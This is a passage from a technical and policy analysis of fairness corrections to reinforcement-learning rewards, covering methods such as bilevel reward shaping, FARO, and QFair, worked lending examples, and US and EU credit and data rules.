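The distance that the Bisimulator tries to reduce also changes with the policy, within the limit that Kemertas and Jepson (2022) proved in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*. One can derive a simple bound of this kind from the formula for the policy-dependent metric. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and suppose a policy update moves at most a share δ of the probability from some actions to others in any state. The average reward in each state then changes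 by at most δR, so the reward difference between two states changes by at most 2δR. The probabilities of the next states also shift, and these effects accumulate over time:

largest change in distance ≤ 2δR / (1 − γ)²

No distance can exceed R/(1 − γ), so the bound is useful only if δ is below (1 − γ)/2. With γ at 0.99, the update must move less than 0.5% of the probability. Under PPO's usual clipping, the objective can still increase as an action's probability rises from 50% to 60%, a change of 10 percentage points and 20 times that limit. The bound therefore can't show that a correction fitted before a normal PPO update still fits afterwards.

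The lending simulation is easier than this worst case. The next applicants are almost the same whether the bank approves or refuses the current one, so the change in distance is at most about 2δR. Kemertas and Jepson also propose cautious updates, which move the policy only part of the way towards its new version.

### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

The Bisimulator adjusts its correction to make corrected rewards similar across groups, without accounting for how the adjustment will change decisions. Bilevel optimisation accounts for this by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains a policy on the corrected reward, and the outer problem chooses the correction whose policy scores best on the designer's real goal.

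Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a bonus f that a designer has already written and learn how much to use it in each situation. The policy trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where z is a learned weight that can be negative. The outer problem adjusts z to maximise the original reward r alone. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues name this as the closest earlier method to their own.

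Hu and colleagues did not study demographic groups, but a designer could set the outer goal to profit minus a penalty for unequal recall. An important advantage over equalising corrected rewards is that a flat bonus for group 2 would not improve the outer score, because it changes no decisions.

The difficulty is to calculate how a small change in the reward affects the outer score. Suppose the bank approves applicants from group 2 with probability p, each approval costs it 0.2, and it approves everyone in group 1. The outer score per applicant is −0.2p − (1 − p)², and the designer can add a bonus b for each approval. One policy update of size η changes the log-odds of approval by ηp(1 − p)(b − 0.2). By the chain rule, raising b slightly changes the outer score at approximately the rate

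[−0.2 + 2(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) × ηp(1 − p)

The three factors are the effect of approvals on the outer score, the effect of the log-odds on approvals, and the effect of the bonus on the log-odds. The rate is 0.05η when the bank approves half of the applicants, but 0.0007η, about 74 times smaller, when it approves 2%, although the disparity is much larger. The signal for raising the bonus is therefore weakest when the bank refuses almost everyone. For a policy that makes no random choices, a small change in the bonus usually changes no decisions, and the rate is then zero.

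This example has one probability and one update, whereas a neural network's parameters depend on every earlier version of the reward. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations:

- Explicit mapping gives the policy the weights z as an extra input, so the software can calculate directly how the policy responds to them.
- Meta-gradient learning calculates the effect of the weights on the latest policy update and ignores earlier ones.
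- Incremental meta-gradient learning carries the effects of earlier updates forward. The formula involves a square matrix with one row for each policy parameter, so a network with a million parameters would have a matrix with a trillion entries.

They tested these methods on simulated robots and on balancing a pole, where the original reward was −1 if the pole fell and zero otherwise, and the extra bonus was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that reduces the lean. The methods made good use of this helpful bonus. In a separate test, they learned good policies even when the supplied bonus was harmful, in some cases by turning it into a useful one. This ability could help a fairness method. For example, an outer goal that counted changes in credit scores could reverse a loan bonus for applicants at score 2, who lose points on average when they borrow.

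In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) learn the whole added reward instead of weights on an existing bonus. Their algorithm updates the policy with the combined reward, then adjusts the added reward by applying the chain rule through that one update. Calculating this adjustment directly would require new experience from the updated policy. To save data, they reuse the old experience and correct for how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions.

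Zheng and colleagues compared this method with A2C, another algorithm that trains a policy and a critic, on 15 Atari games. They ran each system five times per game, for 50 million steps each time, and the learned reward improved results on most games. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because they tried several values for its two extra settings and reported the best results, while keeping the other settings at the values published for A2C.

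In theory, bilevel optimisation keeps each reward fixed until the policy has finished training on it, but in practice these methods change the reward sooner. Zheng and colleagues update both the reward and the policy in every iteration, so the reward can change as often as it does in the Bisimulator. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) warns that learning a shaping reward during training can cause convergence problems because the reward keeps changing. Bilevel methods add an estimate of how the policy will respond, but this requires what Bahrpeyma describes as an additional level of optimisation.

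The outer problem also requires the inner problem to have an unambiguous solution. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that each reward must have either a single best policy or best policies that all score the same in the outer problem. Lending violates this condition whenever a loan breaks even, as happens at score 3 without a bonus or at score 2 with a bonus of exactly 0.2. Approving everyone and approving no one are then equally good for the bank but have very different effects on group 2. A small reward for randomness, like the one Lu and colleagues use to steady their multipliers, would leave a single best policy.

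Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, use penalties to combine the two problems. In its simplest form, the combined goal is

outer score − λ × (best possible corrected return − the policy's corrected return)

With a bonus of 0.3 for loans at score 2, the bank earns 0.1 per applicant by approving everyone and 0.05 by approving half, so a policy that approves half incurs a penalty of 0.05λ. The software can adjust the reward and the policy together without differentiating through the whole training history, but it still has to estimate the best possible return. Shen and colleagues tested their algorithms on several problems, including incentive design, which resembles a regulator choosing payments to change a bank's lending.

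### Fitting the reward once

Developers of language models often train the reward separately. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. If r is the model's score for an answer, the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developers then freeze the reward model and use it to train the language model. This keeps the reward fixed, but any unfairness in the reward model can affect the whole of training.

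Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose FARO, which adds group constraints while the reward model is still learning. For each group, they calculate q, the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. FARO minimises the usual prediction error subject to

|q₁ − qᵢ| ≤ γᵢ for every other group i

where γᵢ is a tolerance, not the discount factor. The researchers call this demographic parity. Another version, which they call counterfactual fairness, makes the comparison separately within categories that may legitimately matter, such as age. A version called equalised odds compares groups separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly.

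Comparing every group with a single reference group requires fewer constraints than comparing every pair. With nine groups, there are 8 comparisons instead of 36. But if two groups are each within 0.02 of the reference group, they can differ from each other by up to 0.04.

In each round, the algorithm trains a reward model from a new random starting point until further training makes little difference. The training loss is the prediction error plus the constraints weighted by multipliers. The algorithm then updates the multipliers. After T rounds, it averages the parameters of all the trained models.

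Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation is at most the sum of three terms. One reflects incomplete training within each round, another shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the last shrinks as the smallest group contributes more data. The proof assumes that the training problem is convex, which ensures that an averaged model does no worse than the individual models do on average. Neural networks don't meet this assumption. Averaging the parameters of networks with different random initializations can produce a model that behaves unlike any of them, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the reward models in the main experiments.

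### Equal rankings and equal outcomes

FARO's constraint requires the reward model to predict each group's preferences with similar confidence, but it does not require equal outcomes. Similar confidence is a reasonable goal because a reward model might otherwise learn only the largest group's preferences.

Suppose a language model recommends whether to approve loans. Human raters prefer approval for 80% of applicants in group 1 and 20% in group 2. A reward model that assigns 90% probability to the raters' choice in every case satisfies FARO's constraint perfectly. If the language model learns to make that choice 90% of the time, it recommends approval for 74% of group 1 and 26% of group 2.

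Now suppose the reward model has learned nothing about group 2 and gives both answers a probability of 50%. It violates the constraint by 0.4, but the language model recommends approval for half of group 2, so the gap in approvals is 24 points, compared with 48 points when the constraint is met.

Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a fair reward produces a policy at least as fair as an unconstrained reward would, apart from a small error. Their training method keeps the language model close to its original version. Its best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

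original probability × exp(reward / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. The proof observes that a larger difference in reward between two answers produces a larger difference in their probabilities. It then concludes that a smaller disparity between groups in the reward model must produce a smaller disparity in the policy.

That conclusion does not follow, because averages can hide differences between prompts. In the example below, the language model starts with equal probabilities for both answers, and β is 0.1. The last three columns give the resulting probability that it picks the preferred answer.

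| Reward model's probability for the preferred answer | Gap in the reward model | Policy, group 1 | Policy, group 2 | Gap in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: always 70%. Group 2: 90% for half the prompts, 50% for the rest | 0 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| Group 1: always 70%. Group 2: always 90% | 20 points | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The small β turns a modest preference into near certainty but leaves an even split unchanged. The reward model with equal averages therefore produces the less equal policy. A fair reward may produce a fair policy in many real cases, but this proof does not guarantee it.

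### What the FARO experiments measured

Choi and colleagues tested FARO on census data, using it to predict whether someone was employed. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007, compared with 0.026 for a method that adjusts the finished predictions. Accuracy was about the same for all methods.

They then trained reward models for three small language models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' demographic attributes. They tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The ambiguous questions don't give enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown". The table shows the bias score on these questions, where zero means no bias.

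| Language model | Original | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalised odds | FARO, counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, by more than half for Gemma with demographic parity. Changes in accuracy on the same questions ranged from −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points. However, the comparison is with the original language models, not with an unconstrained reward model trained on the same preferences. Training on PRISM might have reduced bias even without the constraints.

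In another test, each language model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. The prompts mention people from many demographic groups. With Gemma, the toxicity of the chosen responses relative to ordinary ones was 0.71 in the baseline and between 0.19 and 0.46 with FARO. The improvements were much smaller for the other two models; the largest was from 1.01 to 0.93. This test measures average toxicity, not whether responses about some groups are more toxic than others.

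In both tests, the reward model chose among existing answers, and the paper does not describe using reinforcement learning to train a language model on the FARO reward. The tests therefore show that the constraints can produce a reward model that is useful for judging answers, but not how well the reward works once a policy learns to maximise it. Staleness could then become a problem, because training might lead the language model to write answers unlike any that the raters compared.

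### Equal average rewards

Kefan Song and colleagues at the University of Virginia define demographic parity differently, as an equal average reward for every group. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), they tested eight published reward models. The groups were researchers in eight academic fields, not people of different races or sexes. They collected 2,000 papers from each field and used the reward models to score each paper's real abstract as a response to a prompt requesting an abstract for its title.

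For each of the eight reward models, average scores differed by more than chance would explain in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The models also tended to favour the same fields, which suggests that they share some cause of bias. The study assumes that abstracts in every field are equally good, so it treats any difference in score as unfair.

Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are also fairer, because the two that ranked highest on a standard test had the smallest differences between fields relative to their average score, at 10% and 12%. This measure is unreliable because adding the same number to every score changes it, even though the model still compares any two answers in the same way. If two fields have average scores of 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the overall average, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%. One of the eight models had a difference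 of −112% because its average score was negative.

A more basic problem with comparing averages is that a reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so the preferences don't determine how scores compare across prompts. The language model also learns by comparing answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every physics answer and none to economics answers therefore doesn't change the best policy, just as the flat bonus didn't in lending. So comparing the average scores for physicists and economists doesn't show whether one group will get better answers than the other.

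In a master's thesis, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, Song (2025) reports that biases in a reward model can carry over into Phi-1.5, a small language model trained on its rewards. Adding the same bonus to every answer in a field would not change the best policy, so a lasting effect would have to come from differences in how the reward model compares answers within each field. For instance, it might distinguish good answers from bad ones more reliably in some fields than in others.

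### Leaving the trained policy alone

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and adjust a trained policy's actions as it chooses them. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with QFair, a critic that estimates how each action will affect fairness. The original policy's parameters stay frozen.

QFair applies when the reward is a sum of several components, such as the populations of two species. It keeps a running total for each component and combines the totals into a welfare score, which gives the lowest total the largest weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for the lower total and 0.5 for the higher one, and the totals so far are 10 and 2. Adding 1 to the smaller total gives a welfare score of 3 + 5 = 8, while adding 1 to the larger one gives 2 + 5.5 = 7.5. If the totals were swapped, the other action would be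 better, so QFair needs the running totals as well as the state.

For training, each action's reward is the change it causes in the welfare score. These changes add up to the final welfare score minus the initial one. The critic learns from records of the original policy, with 10% of actions chosen at random. In the experiments, it trained for half as many steps as the original policy.

In use, the adjusted probability of an action is proportional to

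original probability × exp(λ × QFair's score)

where λ is a fixed setting that controls the strength of the adjustment. Before applying the formula, the software rescales the scores in each state to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a bank approves an applicant with probability 2% and QFair favours approval, the scores become +1 for approving and −1 for refusing. The chance of approval rises to 13% with λ at 1 and to 53% with λ at 2. With only two actions, this rescaling discards the size of the benefit, so a tiny improvement in welfare has the same effect on the decision as a large one.

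The formula can't make the system take an action whose original probability is zero. It also accounts for only one change at a time, because QFair estimates what will happen if the original policy makes every later decision. Siddique and colleagues prove that this adjustment is optimal for an approximation of the welfare goal that is accurate only near the original policy.

A simulated farm with four crops, where fairness means harvesting similar amounts of each, may show the effect of these limits. The table compares the original PPO policy, the same policy with QFair, and three systems trained on the welfare goal from the start.

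| System | Total harvest | Share from the largest crop | Smallest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 100% | 0.01 |
| PPO with QFair | 804 | 90% | 0.03 |
| PPO trained for welfare | 483 | 42% | 52.12 |
| A2C trained for welfare | 613 | 100% | 0.00 |
| DQN trained for welfare | 619 | 90% | 0.05 |

QFair raised the total harvest and spread it slightly more evenly, but the system still harvested almost none of the smallest crop. Reaching a neglected crop takes several moves in the same direction. If a crop is five moves away and the original policy never heads towards it, random choices will produce that sequence about once in 100 million attempts. The records may therefore contain almost no evidence that the trip is worthwhile, much as the lending records contained few loans to group 2.

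Training for welfare was not reliable either. Only PPO produced a balanced harvest when trained this way, and it harvested 40% less in total than PPO with QFair. QFair did better in a simulation of sea otters and abalone, the shellfish they eat, where every action affects the balance between the species. The adjusted systems had the most equal populations and the highest numbers of the rarer species in that simulation.

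Siddique and colleagues did not test QFair on demographic groups. A bank could apply it to them by recording a separate benefit for each group, such as repaid loans, and dividing by the group's size so that a small group would not appear disadvantaged merely because it has fewer members. The bank's profit from each group would be a poor choice of benefit, because profits can be equal even when recall differs greatly between groups.

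## Objections to using group membership in the reward

A reward correction can pay a decision-maker more for helping a member of one group than for helping a member of another, and to many people that is itself discrimination. The argument has four steps:

1. Under a group-dependent reward, the same decision can earn different amounts for two applicants who differ only in group.
2. A system trained on that reward will therefore treat some of these applicants differently.
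3. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying are alike in everything that matters to a loan decision.
4. It is wrong, and often unlawful, to treat people who are alike in the relevant ways differently because of their race or sex.

Suppose Anna is in group 1, Beth is in group 2, and both have a score of 2 in the seven-score lending simulation. A loan to either would lose the bank 0.2 on average, but with the earlier bonus of 0.3 for each loan to group 2, the bank approves Beth and refuses Anna.

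Some formal definitions of fairness reflect this objection. Shahin Jabbari and colleagues proposed one in 2017. As Reuel and Ma describe it, a system may not favour one action over another unless the favoured action has a higher expected long-term reward. Approving Beth breaks this rule under the original reward, where refusing her is worth 0.2 more, but not under the corrected reward, where approving her is worth 0.1 more. The definition can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which reward to use.

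The second step doesn't always follow from the first. A flat bonus changes no decisions in the simulation, and a bank that approves everyone treats Anna and Beth alike. The Bisimulator's lending policies seem to have approved almost everyone, so they probably treated very few pairs like Anna and Beth differently.

The third step assumes that a score is equally informative about everyone. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out that lenders often have less data about groups they excluded in the past, which makes predictions about those groups less certain. They suggest raising the chance of a loan when the prediction is uncertain, whatever the applicant's group, and they distinguish this from affirmative action. In their simulations, this exploration improved measures of fairness without reducing the lender's expected benefit. But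 it only helps where a disparity comes from missing data. In the seven-score simulation, a bank that has learned the repayment rates no longer has this uncertainty, and the groups' scores still differ.

Lee and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can treat similar people differently even without a fairness correction, because it learns partly by making random choices. A bank using it might refuse a good applicant just to explore. They warn that this could create legal liability even if the final policy is better for the group as a whole.

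### Two replies

One reply is that ignoring the sensitive attribute doesn't make a system neutral. A bank that doesn't know an applicant's race may know their postcode, which can be a proxy for race. This is a good reason to measure outcomes by group, but it doesn't justify preferring Beth to Anna. It also doesn't explain the disparity in the simulation, where the bank's most profitable rule already ignores the group.

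The other reply is that the reward is used only during training. Once the bank starts using the policy to make loans, the policy no longer receives a bonus for lending to Beth. Whether this answers the objection depends on the policy's inputs.

### Policies that see the group and policies that don't

A group-aware policy, such as the Bisimulator's, takes group membership as an input. A group-blind policy learns from the same corrected reward but takes only the score as input. Yang and colleagues' COVID-19 screening system was group-blind, since ethnicity affected its reward but was not among its inputs.

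A group-blind policy treats Anna and Beth the same because they have the same score, so its decision depends on the average bonus at that score. In the invented population used earlier, 20 people in group 1 and 80 in group 2 have a score of 2. The average bonus for lending to them is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than the expected loss of 0.2, so the bank approves them all.

| | No correction | Group-aware policy | Group-blind policy |
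|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (group 1, score 2) | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Beth (group 2, score 2) | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Recall, group 1 | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Recall, group 2 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank's profit (original reward) | 40 | 24 | 20 |

Here the group-blind policy treats people with equal scores equally and closes the recall gap, at an extra cost of 4. This works because most people with a score of 2 are in group 2. If group 1 were ten times as large, 200 of the 280 people with that score would belong to it. The average bonus would fall to about 0.09, and the bank would refuse both Anna and Beth. To get them approved, the designer would have to raise the bonus above 0.7. The bank would then lose 56 on loans at this score, compared with 16 under a group-aware policy. A group-blind policy therefore cannot target help, which matters most when the disadvantaged group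 is small.

Hiding group membership from the policy may also fail to keep it from affecting decisions. Suppose the policy's inputs include postcode, and group 2 makes up 90% of the applicants with a score of 2 in the north of a city but 30% in the south. The average bonus for approving these applicants is 0.27 in the north and 0.09 in the south, so the bank approves them in the north and refuses them in the south. Postcode is unrelated to repayment in this example, and the policy uses it only because the corrected reward makes it a useful proxy for group membership.

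PPO's critic can use group membership during training because the bank needs only the policy afterwards. DQN has no separate policy, so a group-blind version would have to leave group membership out of its value estimates.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues gave their policies group membership as an input, so their results don't directly show how well a group-blind Bisimulator would work. If their policies did approve nearly everyone, removing that input would probably have made little difference in that simulation.

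### US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, extended in 1976, prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, religion, national origin and age. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", also known as disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral practice harmed one group disproportionately. The lender could defend the practice on the grounds that it met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well. A fairness correction that cost little profit could have been evidence of a less unequal alternative.

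The federal government has dropped this test from the regulation. In April 2025, an executive order required agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed the change to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the change without amendment in April 2026.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the case against the "effects test", which judges lenders by the effects of their actions. The Act has no wording about effects, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making housing "unavailable" because of race. Opponents cited the expectation in a 1976 Senate report that courts would look at effects, and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB gave the report less weight than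 the statute, and replied that lenders who use neutral criteria as proxies for race would still be liable. It also worried that the test encouraged lenders to balance their decisions by race, which might be unconstitutional.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The court has scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027.

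The legal risk is clearest for policies that use group membership as an input. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not take a prohibited characteristic into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. A separate provision forbids considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Both provisions have exceptions, but no general one for helping a disadvantaged group. A US lender therefore probably couldn't use the Bisimulator, as published, to correct for race or sex.

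Age is different, because a lender may favour applicants aged 62 or over. A reward bonus for lending to them therefore appears to be lawful under this section, even if the policy takes age as an input. Lenders could also previously reserve special credit programmes for people of a particular race or sex. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the 2026 changes, which ended the use of race, colour, national origin and sex as criteria for these programmes.

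The legal position of group-blind policies is less clear. According to the CFPB's official commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Since this includes "advantaging", intending to help a group would not be a defence. The postcode policy described above looks vulnerable because the designer chose the reward to help group 2 and the policy learned a proxy as a result. A policy that uses only credit scores is easier to defend because scores predict repayment, but an opponent could still argue that the lender considered race when it trained the system. Section 1002.6 doesn't mention training, and this use of a reward appears to be untested in court.

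A mortgage lender may be liable for an unjustified racial disparity but have few clearly lawful ways to use race to correct it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and some state laws do too. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check for such disparities. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the Fair Housing Act or state laws.

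### EU rules on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its obligations for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the delay comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026.

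The amendments also added Article 4a, which allows developers to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for high-risk systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate for the purpose. The developer must also restrict re-use of the data, keep it secure and delete it after correcting the bias. DLA Piper notes that developers must meet all of these conditions. The permission also covers developers and users of other AI systems.

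These conditions are easier to meet with a group-blind policy than with a group-aware one. A lender could use ethnicity to train a group-blind system and check the result, then delete the records. A group-aware policy would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the lender used it, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. Corrections that need regular refitting and multipliers that keep adjusting after training raise a similar problem.

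Article 4a covers the use of data, not the fairness of the decisions, so a lender that met all its conditions could still break EU equality law by refusing Anna and approving Beth. EU data protection law counts ethnicity, religion and health as special categories of data, but not sex or age, so a correction based on sex doesn't depend on this permission. How regulators will apply "strictly necessary" to a learned reward correction is untested.

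### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many lenders and hospitals don't know which demographic groups people belong to. EQPO, the method for training medical models that gives more weight to small or poorly served groups, has a version for this situation. It uses a standard clustering method to group patients by the rewards the model received for its answers about them, and treats each cluster as if it were a demographic group.

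The clusters match real demographic groups only weakly. Dai and colleagues hid all the demographic labels during training, then compared the clusters with them. The adjusted Rand index was 0.109 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Normalised mutual information, which doesn't correct for chance, was 0.355. Some clusters did differ by age. In one set of breast scans, patients over 75 made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of another. Cluster membership was stable in later training, but stable clusters need not correspond to demographic groups.

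The method of comparing patients may add noise. As the paper describes it, the software compares the first answer about one patient with the first answer about another, and so on, although the order of the answers is arbitrary. If only the first of five answers is right for one patient and only the last is right for another, the two cases are equally hard, but the distance between them is the same as between a case with no right answers and one with two.

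The table compares this version of EQPO with plain GRPO.

| | QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO without labels | MedGemma-4B, GRPO | MedGemma-4B, EQPO without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.6 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Largest gap in accuracy (points) | 10.1 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Gap in recall | 10.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Gap in precision | 16.6 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 |

The accuracy gap shrank for both models, but the precision gap grew for both, and MedGemma's recall gap nearly doubled. The 27% reduction in MedGemma's precision gap reported in the paper's abstract comes from training with labels, although the abstract could be read to mean that the reduction came from training without them.

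This approach is better understood as help for hard cases than as a way to find hidden groups. That may be a worthwhile goal, and it requires no sensitive data. But the approach would work poorly in lending, because every refusal earns the bank zero. It could not distinguish between people the bank always refuses, whatever their group or chance of repaying.

### Overlapping, wrong and changing labels

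Dai and colleagues assume that each patient belongs to one demographic group, and the Bisimulator likewise assigns each person to a single group. But people have a race, a sex and an age at the same time, and correcting for each characteristic separately can miss large disparities. If a bank approved all Black men and white women but refused all Black women and white men, and the four groups were the same size, approval rates would be 50% for each race and each sex.

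Treating every combination as its own group avoids this but leaves less data for each group. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, which gives the Bisimulator 780 pairs to compare, up from 45 in its ten-group test. A batch of 512 decisions would contain about 13 for each combination, and fewer for rare ones. The algorithms by Eaton and colleagues can handle many overlapping groups, but no algorithm can make up for a lack of data on combinations with very few people.

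Separate bonuses can also combine in unexpected ways. If the reward adds 0.15 for each loan to a woman and 0.15 for each loan to a member of an ethnic minority, the bonuses for a minority woman add up to 0.3. At score 2, the combined bonus makes a loan worthwhile but a single bonus does not, so white women and minority men get no extra loans.

Errors in the records can make a policy look fairer than it is. Suppose the bank has recorded the wrong group for 20% of people in the invented population. A group-aware policy with the 0.3 bonus approves everyone recorded as group 2, so the bank measures their recall as 100%. But the policy refuses 16 actual members of group 2 with a score of 2 because they are recorded as group 1, so the group's true recall is 86%. A group-blind policy still approves everyone at this error rate. If the error rate rose above about 22%, the average bonus would fall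 below 0.2, and the group-blind policy would refuse everyone with a score of 2.

People can also change groups, or report a different one. Applicants who report their own group have a reason to choose the one with the bonus if the policy is group-aware, but not if it is group-blind, because then their own label has no effect on the decision about them. Age changes predictably, so a designer can include it in the state and let the system learn what happens when someone turns 62. That would still break the Bisimulator theorem's assumption that groups are fixed.

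### Who should set the correction

The decision-maker has the best information about costs. A bank knows what it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default, so it can calculate that a bonus must exceed 0.2 to change its decisions at score 2. But the bank also has a reason to choose a small correction, or a measure of fairness that it already meets. Measuring fairness by the gap in corrected returns would be especially convenient for the bank, since a flat bonus can remove that gap without the bank making any more loans.

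A regulator is in a better position to decide how much profit lenders should give up for equality, because that is a public question and the same standard can apply to every lender. But setting the bonus itself would be difficult, because the size needed depends on how much a lender loses from a default relative to what it earns from a repayment. If a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, the bonus at score 2 would have to exceed 2 instead of 0.2. A single bonus for all lenders would therefore have no effect at some lenders and lead others to approve almost everybody.

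A more practical approach would be for the regulator to set the fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap, and for each lender to find a correction that meets them. The regulator would then need reliable group labels, evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid, and data on how loans affect borrowers afterwards. Getting some of that evidence requires lending to people the lender would normally refuse. Lee and colleagues would let the amount of such lending depend partly on how much risk the decision-maker is willing to take, but borrowers who default bear some of the risk too.

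Regulators who set targets for outcomes also face political resistance. In comments on Regulation B, one industry group accused the CFPB of exceeding its legal authority by using disparate-impact liability to press independent mortgage banks into lending more to certain groups.

With a group-blind policy, the lender might not need anyone's group label. Such a policy responds only to the average bonus at each score, so a public body with the demographic records could calculate and publish those averages. In the invented population, they would be 0.24 for a loan at score 2 and 0.06 for one at score 5. The lender could train on these averages and reach the same policy as with individual labels. The public body would have to update them as scores changed, and a policy with more inputs would need an average for every combination. In the United States, lenders would still face the question of intent,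 because the bonus would be meant to help one group.
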